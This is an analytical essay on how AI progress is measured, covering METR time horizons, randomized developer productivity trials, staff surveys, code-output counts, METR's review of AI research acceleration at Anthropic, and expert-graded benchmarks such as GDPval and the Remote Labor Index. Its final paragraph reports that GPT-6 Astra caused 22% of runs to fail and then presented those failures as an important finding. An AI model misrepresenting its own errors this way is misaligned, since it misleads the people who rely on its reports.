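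Earlier work had found that horizons vary greatly between fields. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at reading the screen. The METR author estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even within software and research, models have much shorter time horizons on everyday work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

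Ratios that large are hard to explain as noise, though one side of the comparison is an extrapolation, and the two sides cover different kinds of work. METR's tasks are well specified and need no background knowledge, while a company's own work often depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with its code. METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Naam's figures suggest that this difference between the tasks and real work matters far more than any statistical choice in METR's analysis.

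METR may eventually stop using human hours for its main results. Its researchers are trying to train AI judges to estimate how long tasks would take, which would remove the need to time people. They are also trying to collect human data more cheaply and are studying records of how people use AI. One researcher thought that in 2027 METR might be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether an AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

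### What moves the numbers

METR's intervals account for chance in the selection of tasks and in the attempts, but not for uncertainty about the shape of the curve or the accuracy of the human times. In a March 2026 technical note, METR varied its assumptions about both, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the end of the scale. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times further, including the failed attempts that METR leaves out. The last row of this table comes from that reanalysis, and the others come from METR's note.

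| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most models |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | Roughly 25–40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
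| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

METR corrected the mistake in the first row on March 3, 2026. Its software had been penalizing steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. The strongest models pass most of the tasks, so a shallower curve through their results falls to 50% only at longer tasks.

Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. METR's note recalculates Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fitted curve. The flatter curve raises the estimated success rate on day-long tasks, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one.

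AI companies could train on the public tasks. Without those tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine learning research problems on which this model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. In its note, METR takes the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can change the horizon.

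METR's choice of software for running the models seems to matter less. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* objected that METR didn't run models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools Anthropic and OpenAI provide for their models. METR had already tested both and found no significant difference from its usual software.

### Who held the stopwatch

The human times are uncertain. METR estimates in its note that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length (the typical time for suitable experts). The factor is about four for researchers' estimates. Under the same assumptions, the geometric mean of three people's times would usually be within a factor of 1.8, so timing even a few more people per task would reduce the error considerably.

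Because of these errors, the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed. A task is more likely to be at the top of a noisy list if somebody overestimated its length or worked on it unusually slowly. This would inflate the horizons of the models that solve those tasks. The table's adjustment for this is rough, and METR's author couldn't rule out that the true effect is zero.

Skill is another source of error. METR timed competent professionals, but top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Timing them instead would shorten the measured length of every task, and so every horizon. METR ignored failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task would probably take that person more than ten hours, but the attempt isn't included in the average. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's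 difficulty.

An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the rate of progress. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double, and the line on the chart would move up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The METR author had made the same distinction in January, calling the long-run slope one of the most important results and the horizon of any one model much less important.

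Errors that change with task length can distort the slope. If the people who completed the hardest tasks were also the best programmers, their speed would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and the chart would understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more. Nobody has timed most of the long tasks, and systematic errors in METR's estimates for them could also distort the slope.

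### Measuring the AI against people's success rates

METR measures the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. One proposal is to fit a second curve to people's success rates and find the longest task on which the AI is at least as reliable as people. This would be closer to what most readers understand by "human level", and it would not require 80% reliability from an AI on tasks that most experts fail.

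However, the answer depends on where two curves cross, and when the curves are nearly parallel, shifting one of them can move the crossing point a long way. Take the AI from the earlier example, with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. Suppose the curve for people has a slope of 0.5, and they have a 50% chance of finishing a two-hour task. The curves then cross at 128 hours, where both the AI and the people succeed about 5% of the time. If people instead had a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task, the curves would cross at 7.5 minutes.

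Motivation alone could shift people's results this way, since a person paid by the hour may give up on a task that an employee would have to finish. The fixed 50% is arbitrary, but it is the more usable standard until researchers have success rates from people with good reasons to persist.

### Where the exponential comes from

Even if time horizons were measured perfectly, it would still be unclear what their growth means. Lewis denies that benchmark scores can show how much better one model is than another, and he extends this objection to time horizons. In his view, their exponential growth reflects how human working time increases with task difficulty, and need not mean that AI ability is growing exponentially.

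Suppose that an AI moves up one level of difficulty every seven months. Its horizon then depends on how long each level takes people:

| Month | Level the AI has reached | Horizon if each level doubles human time | Horizon if human time grows with the square of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 14 | 3 | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| 21 | 4 | 8 hours | 16 hours |
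| 28 | 5 | 16 hours | 25 hours |

The AI improves at the same steady rate in both columns, but its horizon doubles at regular intervals in the first and takes longer to double each time in the second. Regular doubling can therefore occur with steady progress in ability, and we can't tell from the chart alone whether that progress is steady or exponential.

METR's defense is that the horizon measures something more modest. The METR author describes it as a way to turn benchmark results and human times into an intuitive comparison with people. Human hours form a ratio scale, so an eight-hour task takes twice as long as a four-hour one. The claim that the length of software task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every seven months doesn't depend on a theory of ability. METR also found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line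 or a hyperbola. This confirms the pattern but doesn't answer Lewis's question about its cause.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The assumption held fairly well over most of the range of task lengths but failed between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

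This supports Lewis's view that equal multiples of human time needn't be equal steps for AI. It also suggests that the problem is smaller for recent models, whose horizons are all well above 30 minutes, where the assumption is roughly true. But Fithian's difficulty scale comes partly from item response theory, which relies on the same kind of assumptions about spacing that Lewis questions. The scale can show that equal multiples of human time don't always add equal difficulty for AI, but it can't establish how fast ability itself is growing.

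METR's chart is therefore good evidence that AIs can do much longer software tasks than before, and fairly good evidence of how fast that length is growing. It doesn't show that AI becomes twice as capable, or twice as useful, each time the horizon doubles. The METR author similarly says of automation that an AI with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix.

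The horizon may eventually grow faster than exponentially. The METR author sees a good argument for this, because an AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Forecasts are very sensitive to how soon and how sharply growth departs from exponential, and there is little data on either. In the AI Futures Project's model at the time of the January note, changing this assumption alone could move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

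## Measuring how much AI speeds up work when few will work without it

A time horizon measures what an AI can do by itself. Companies and governments also want to know its uplift, or how much it helps the people who use it. The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomized trial that assigns tasks at random to be done with or without AI. Participants must therefore be willing to do some of their work without it.

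### A slowdown in early 2025

In early 2025, METR could still find programmers willing to work without AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their project for five years on average and earned $150 an hour for taking part.

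Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. There were 246 tasks, of which 136 allowed AI and 110 didn't. Developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was:

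change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. The 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts whom METR asked for predictions were further off. The economists predicted a 39% cut and the machine learning experts 38%.

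The trial randomized tasks rather than developers, so each developer worked both with and without AI, and differences in skill between developers mattered little. By chance, the tasks where AI was allowed were still slightly harder. The raw averages differed by 34%, and adjusting for difficulty with the developers' own forecasts reduced this to 19%. The confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is stronger evidence that these developers slowed down than of the size of the slowdown.

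The slowdown may have occurred because the developers knew their code very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code, smaller projects or later models. The tools they tested are long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about programming with AI in late 2026. The developers' mistaken belief that AI had helped them is still relevant, because much of the later evidence on uplift is people's beliefs about it.

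### Developers who wouldn't go without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February, with a warning that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
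| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero. Based on conversations with participants, METR still thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. It considered the trial only very weak evidence of how much more, and the measured speed-up probably too low, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only 2.

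A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial covers 80 hours of work, which AI cuts to 72, and the measured saving is only 10%.

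*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found signs of the same pattern in the tasks that developers submitted. The estimated speed-up was 6% over the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can tell roughly where AI will help, including the tasks they withheld would have raised the average speed-up. Nobody can calculate by how much, because the trial has no completion times for those tasks.

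METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. The first trial took about 490 hours, or roughly $74,000 in pay. If tasks in the second trial also averaged two hours, 800 of them would have cost $240,000 at the old rate and $80,000 at the new one.

Higher pay wouldn't have solved every problem. Some developers finished fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on something else, and then couldn't say how long either had taken.

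METR's plans for a redesign involve trade-offs. Short, intensive experiments with better pay should bring back some of the people who refused to take part. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the work would be less realistic. METR could also have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce bias in the choice of tasks, but heavy users of AI would be even less willing to sign up. The trial would also need more people to detect the same effect, because no developer would work both with and without AI.

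### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys can estimate the speedup without a control group by asking respondents to compare how they did with how they think they would have done without AI. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported a survey in which the median respondent thought AI had tripled the speed of their work. Respondents' estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

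METR had expected speed to overstate value in this way, because people who can do a task in a third of the time will take on tasks that weren't worth doing before. Those tasks add less value than the ones they would have done anyway.

Respondents answered the same question about different dates. They put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Their answers were mostly consistent with one another, and METR removed only 3% of respondents as anomalous. But developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI saved time, even though their estimates of its effect hardly changed between the start and the end, and their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6). METR staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates in the survey than other respondents.

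Surveys matter more when companies use them to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued, partly from a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's May review concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have affected the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the results.

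METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had focused on full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it replaced researchers. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case also relied on internal test suites and monitoring that the public couldn't see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep them private.

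Even a careful survey needs to define "four times as productive." That figure circulated as the effect of Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's employees. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines it strictly. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee who answers "four times" may mean only that some programming tasks now take a quarter of the time.

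### Counting output

Companies can avoid relying on memory by counting what their employees produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company merged eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity and not quality.

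Becker and colleagues explained that counts of lines or code changes can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write longer code that does the same thing and developers may split one change into several. In their own trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, yet took 19% longer to finish. Some of the extra code may have been useful, since developers sometimes did more than the task required, but it was unclear how this affected completion times.

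A similar gap could appear further along the path from code to product. Suppose AI triples the amount of code a company's programmers write, but the company releases only a third more versions of its software and downloads don't increase. Counting code would then suggest a far larger gain than counting releases. Releases are an imperfect measure too, since each could contain more improvements than before. But if that were the main reason for the gap, we would expect more downloads.

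A company that wants a quick measure of AI's effect can count code, because the counts respond within days, but they can mislead badly. Finished products are closer to what people care about, but they take longer to appear and depend on more than programming.

### Estimating from records, and the share led by AI

Researchers can also estimate the speedup from transcripts, the records of what a person asked an AI to do and what it did. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists automated analysis of transcripts among the alternatives to its trials. The speedup is the estimated time a person would have needed to do the same work without AI, divided by the time the user actually spent.

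This avoids asking users how productive they feel, but a person or model still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's researchers are often wrong by a large factor when they estimate task lengths for its time horizons, and there is no reason to expect much better estimates here.

Even perfect estimates of how long tasks would take without AI can overstate how much AI raises the value of the work. Suppose that a programmer finishes five tasks in an eight-hour day with AI, and that each would have taken four hours without it. The transcripts would show 20 hours of work done in 8, a speed-up of 2.5 times. Without AI, the programmer would have done only two tasks, but would have picked the two most important. If those were worth 10 and 8 points and the other three were worth 1 point each, AI raised the value of the day's work from 18 points to 21, or by 17%.

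Another approach is to estimate how much of the work AI leads. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate. If they consistently overrate Claude's role, the estimates are too high, but the increase may still be real. A change in the rating model or in the kind of work recorded could also distort the increase.

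The share of AI-led work also doesn't translate directly into speed. If people would otherwise have done all of that 26% themselves, and supervising it took no time, they could finish the same work in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35. The gain would be smaller if the AI mostly led experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, but AI may also speed up the work that people still lead, which would make the gain larger.

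In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Such a forecast assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over to AI as the first 26%. This is a strong assumption, because companies have good reason to hand over the easiest work first.

### From faster coding to faster research

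For AI companies, the most important question about uplift is whether AI speeds up the development of better AI. A large speed-up in coding leads to a smaller speed-up in that development, because the gain shrinks at two steps in between.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose it takes half of a 40-hour week, and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same work would then take 22.5 hours, with 20 for other activities and 2.5 for coding. That is a speed-up of 40 ÷ 22.5, or about 1.8. If coding took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 2.

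Researchers' work, in turn, is only one of the inputs to research. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up can still wait days for a training run. Economists often represent this with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power. If labor and computing power matter equally, the formula is:

research progress = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

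With the same computing power, researchers who work 1.8 times as fast make progress √1.8, or about 1.3, times as fast. An eightfold speedup in coding therefore makes research about a third faster.

The example starts from the speed of coding, whereas Anthropic reported the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

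Part of the dispute is about how code combines with other work. If a project always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. The LessWrong version of Kwa's note includes this point. An eightfold increase means the proportions changed or much of the new code does little. Researchers may be replacing other work with code, for instance by running many variations of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If so, Kwa's estimate could be about right. But if AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold figure is inflated. Counting lines can't distinguish these explanations.

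### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR tried to measure from inside Anthropic how much AI speeds up work. The project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training, computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

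Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with internal benchmarks added, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

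METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than running a trial, so it had to judge how much of the change was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as a cause, but other causes were harder to separate. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more of them.

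METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. By that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR called the judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the figure.

Readers can't check much of this. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is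 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasizes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding was redacted.

Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since competitors could use a list of what sped up its research. The redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR took no payment for the work, controlled its own conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered. But it depends on companies for future access, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could put that access at risk. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR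 had reached a conclusion on it.

Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes the conclusion somewhat more credible, because evaluators who change their minds after seeing confidential data are more persuasive than those who find what they predicted, though this is no substitute for the data.

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026, which said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a statement that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level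 of acceleration that was occurring".

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. When reasonable estimates run from 1.3 to 3, no measurement can settle whether a company is at 1.9 or 2.1, so "not yet 2" implied more precision than the evidence supported.

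### How much faster must the researchers be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from research progress to labor and concludes that if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, tripling progress in methods with the same computing power for experiments requires nine (three squared) times as much labor.

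| Share of earlier progress due to better methods | Speed-up needed in methods | Speed-up needed in labor |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 | 9 |
| Two-thirds | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| All | 2 | 4 |

Cotra's range is likewise about 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers need ever more help to maintain the new pace. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match.

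The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The result depends heavily on the formula's exponent on labor, which Cotra sets at 0.5 for simplicity. To make progress in methods 2.5 times as fast, labor would have to speed up by a factor of 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7, and by a factor of 21 with an exponent of 0.3. The staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation explains how a worker's twelvefold speed-up and a company's twofold one can both be true, but it can't show that either figure is right.

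### Testing people and AI together

If people no longer work without AI, researchers could stop asking them to do so in studies. Kulveit and colleagues (2026) argue for testing teams of people and AI instead of testing AI against people.

Developers who left METR's trial because they wouldn't give up their AI tools could take part in a test of people working with AI, since they could work as they normally do. Researchers could give the same tasks to an AI alone and to people using that AI. Comparing the results would show what people still add, which matters to an employer deciding how closely to supervise an AI. *TasteVal*, a test of research judgment, already does part of this by giving its human experts an AI coding assistant.

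A human-AI team's score is harder to interpret than the score of an AI alone. A poor result may mean that the AI is weak, that the people used it badly, or that they trusted it when they shouldn't have. Only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used the Cursor editor before, so even professionals may be new to the tool they are tested with. Researchers would need to report the participants' experience with AI as carefully as their expertise in the subject.

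Team tests also have the same costs that led researchers to move away from human baselines. Each new model needs new sessions, with enough people to distinguish the model's effect from differences between participants. Old results go out of date as people get better at working with AI, so a rise in scores from one year to the next may not come from the model.

Team tests also would not measure the total uplift from AI, which METR's trials were designed to find. They can show that people do better with one AI than with another, but measuring total uplift requires some people to work without any AI. Using last year's model as the comparison avoids that requirement, but only if developers are willing to go back to it. To assess risks from an AI that acts without supervision, researchers would still have to test the AI alone.

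## Real work graded by experts

Researchers can test an AI against work that people have already finished, so they don't have to ask anyone to give up AI. They give the AI the same assignment and ask an expert in the field to compare the two results. In blind paired grading, the expert doesn't know which result came from the AI, and either picks the better one or calls a tie. Researchers can reuse the human work for every new model, but they need new grading each time.

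*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the best-known test of this kind. It covers 44 occupations in which people work mostly on computers, chosen from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task takes a person about seven hours on average. In one task, described by Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet and look up the relevant standards online. OpenAI has made 220 of the tasks public, and experts in each occupation graded the AI's work on those.

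The grading was not completely blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who disliked AI writing could therefore have recognized it and marked it down.

### Wins, ties and parity

The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result at the launch, 47.6%. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%.

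A win-or-tie rate of 50% sounds like parity with the experts, but it is slightly below it. If two equally good professionals competed and graders called a tie 20% of the time, each would win 40% of comparisons, and each would have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Counting a tie as half a win gives both of them 50%. The choice also affects how far apart two models appear:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Win or tie | Ties counted as half |
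|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 71% | 60.5% |

Brand and Burnham prefer the win-or-tie rate because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human work. That rate makes sense for judging whether AI work is good enough to replace a professional's, but counting ties as half a win is better for judging which of the two is stronger.

Expert graders often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues score an AI win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement between experts averaged 71%. This is only moderate, because graders who tossed a coin would agree half the time when a model is level with the professionals.

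Disagreement of this size pulls win rates toward 50%. Suppose there are no ties, one piece of work is always truly better, and graders make mistakes at random. Two graders who each choose correctly 82% of the time will agree in about 70% of comparisons (0.82² + 0.18²). A model that did better work than the professional on every task would win only 82% of comparisons, and a model that never did would still win 18%. GPT-5.2 Pro's score may therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks. But some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in taste, and in those comparisons neither choice is a mistake.

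### What a win leaves out

GDPval's instructions contain everything the AI needs, whereas at work people often have to find out what the client wants and where the data is. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what was missing.

The AI also gets only one attempt, with no comments from a boss or client. An earlier experiment, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, allowed two rounds of comments on one of its tasks. This is closer to normal work, but the result then depends partly on the person giving the comments.

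A win rate also treats all losses alike. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. They judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human work in about 48% of the ratings, unfit for use in 26%, and catastrophic in 3%. Catastrophic meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis. In the remaining 23%, they thought GPT-5 should have won.

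Someone has to check the AI's work before using it, and if it isn't good enough, do the task again. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as follows:

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and it won 39% of comparisons. If a person reviews GPT-5's work and does the task themselves the other 61% of the time, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced the work about 90 times as fast as a person, but using it this way would make the person only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of comparisons, people would have been slower than without AI.

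This calculation is unfair to the AI because human work often needs review too, but it also leaves out the cost of serious errors that a reviewer misses. Using GPT-5's work without any review would save about $360 per task. GPT-5 didn't win 61% of the tasks. If 3% of those, or 1.8% of all tasks, ended in catastrophe, an average cost of about $20,000 per catastrophe would cancel the saving. A catastrophe would cost much less in some occupations and could easily cost more in medicine.

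### Freelance projects

Many jobs are longer and less tidy than GDPval's tasks. For *Remote Labor Index*, a study run by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, for an average of $41 each. The study's 240 projects include product animations, music, architecture and data analysis. They had taken the freelancers an average of 29 hours, and their original price averaged $633.

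The graders see the freelancer's work and the AI's, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. They know which work is the freelancer's, so the comparison is not blind. Mazeika and colleagues considered grading against detailed lists of requirements, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

At launch, the best AI system passed on 2.5% of projects. Graders agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but agreement was easy because nearly all the AI work was unacceptable. Graders who accepted 2.5% of projects at random, without looking at them, would agree 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The 94% is therefore little evidence that graders could recognize the rare acceptable project.

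By February 2026 the best score was 4%, while the best GDPval score was 74%. The projects take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks and often involve images, video or 3D models, which AIs handle less well than text. The testing also accounted for some of the difference. Brand and Burnham report that the original evaluations gave the AI one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The researchers fixed much of this before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 4%. However, design programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux system they used.

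The most recent large improvement also came with better testing software. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on Center for AI Safety results, Claude Fable 5 passed on 16.1% of projects in July, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The systems now had 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50, so its larger budget may explain part of its lead. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, its score would still have been 14.6%.

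新智元 also reports that, unlike in programming, projects that took people longer weren't reliably harder for AI. If so, METR's method of measuring difficulty in human hours may not suit much freelance work.

### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, whose standard it knows exactly. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, research planning and the study of data centers. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

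People then graded the work against a list of requirements for each task, so this test compares the AI with an employer's standard rather than a particular person's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%.

They warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Even if the rest of the report was good, someone would have had to notice the mistake and rerun the experiment.

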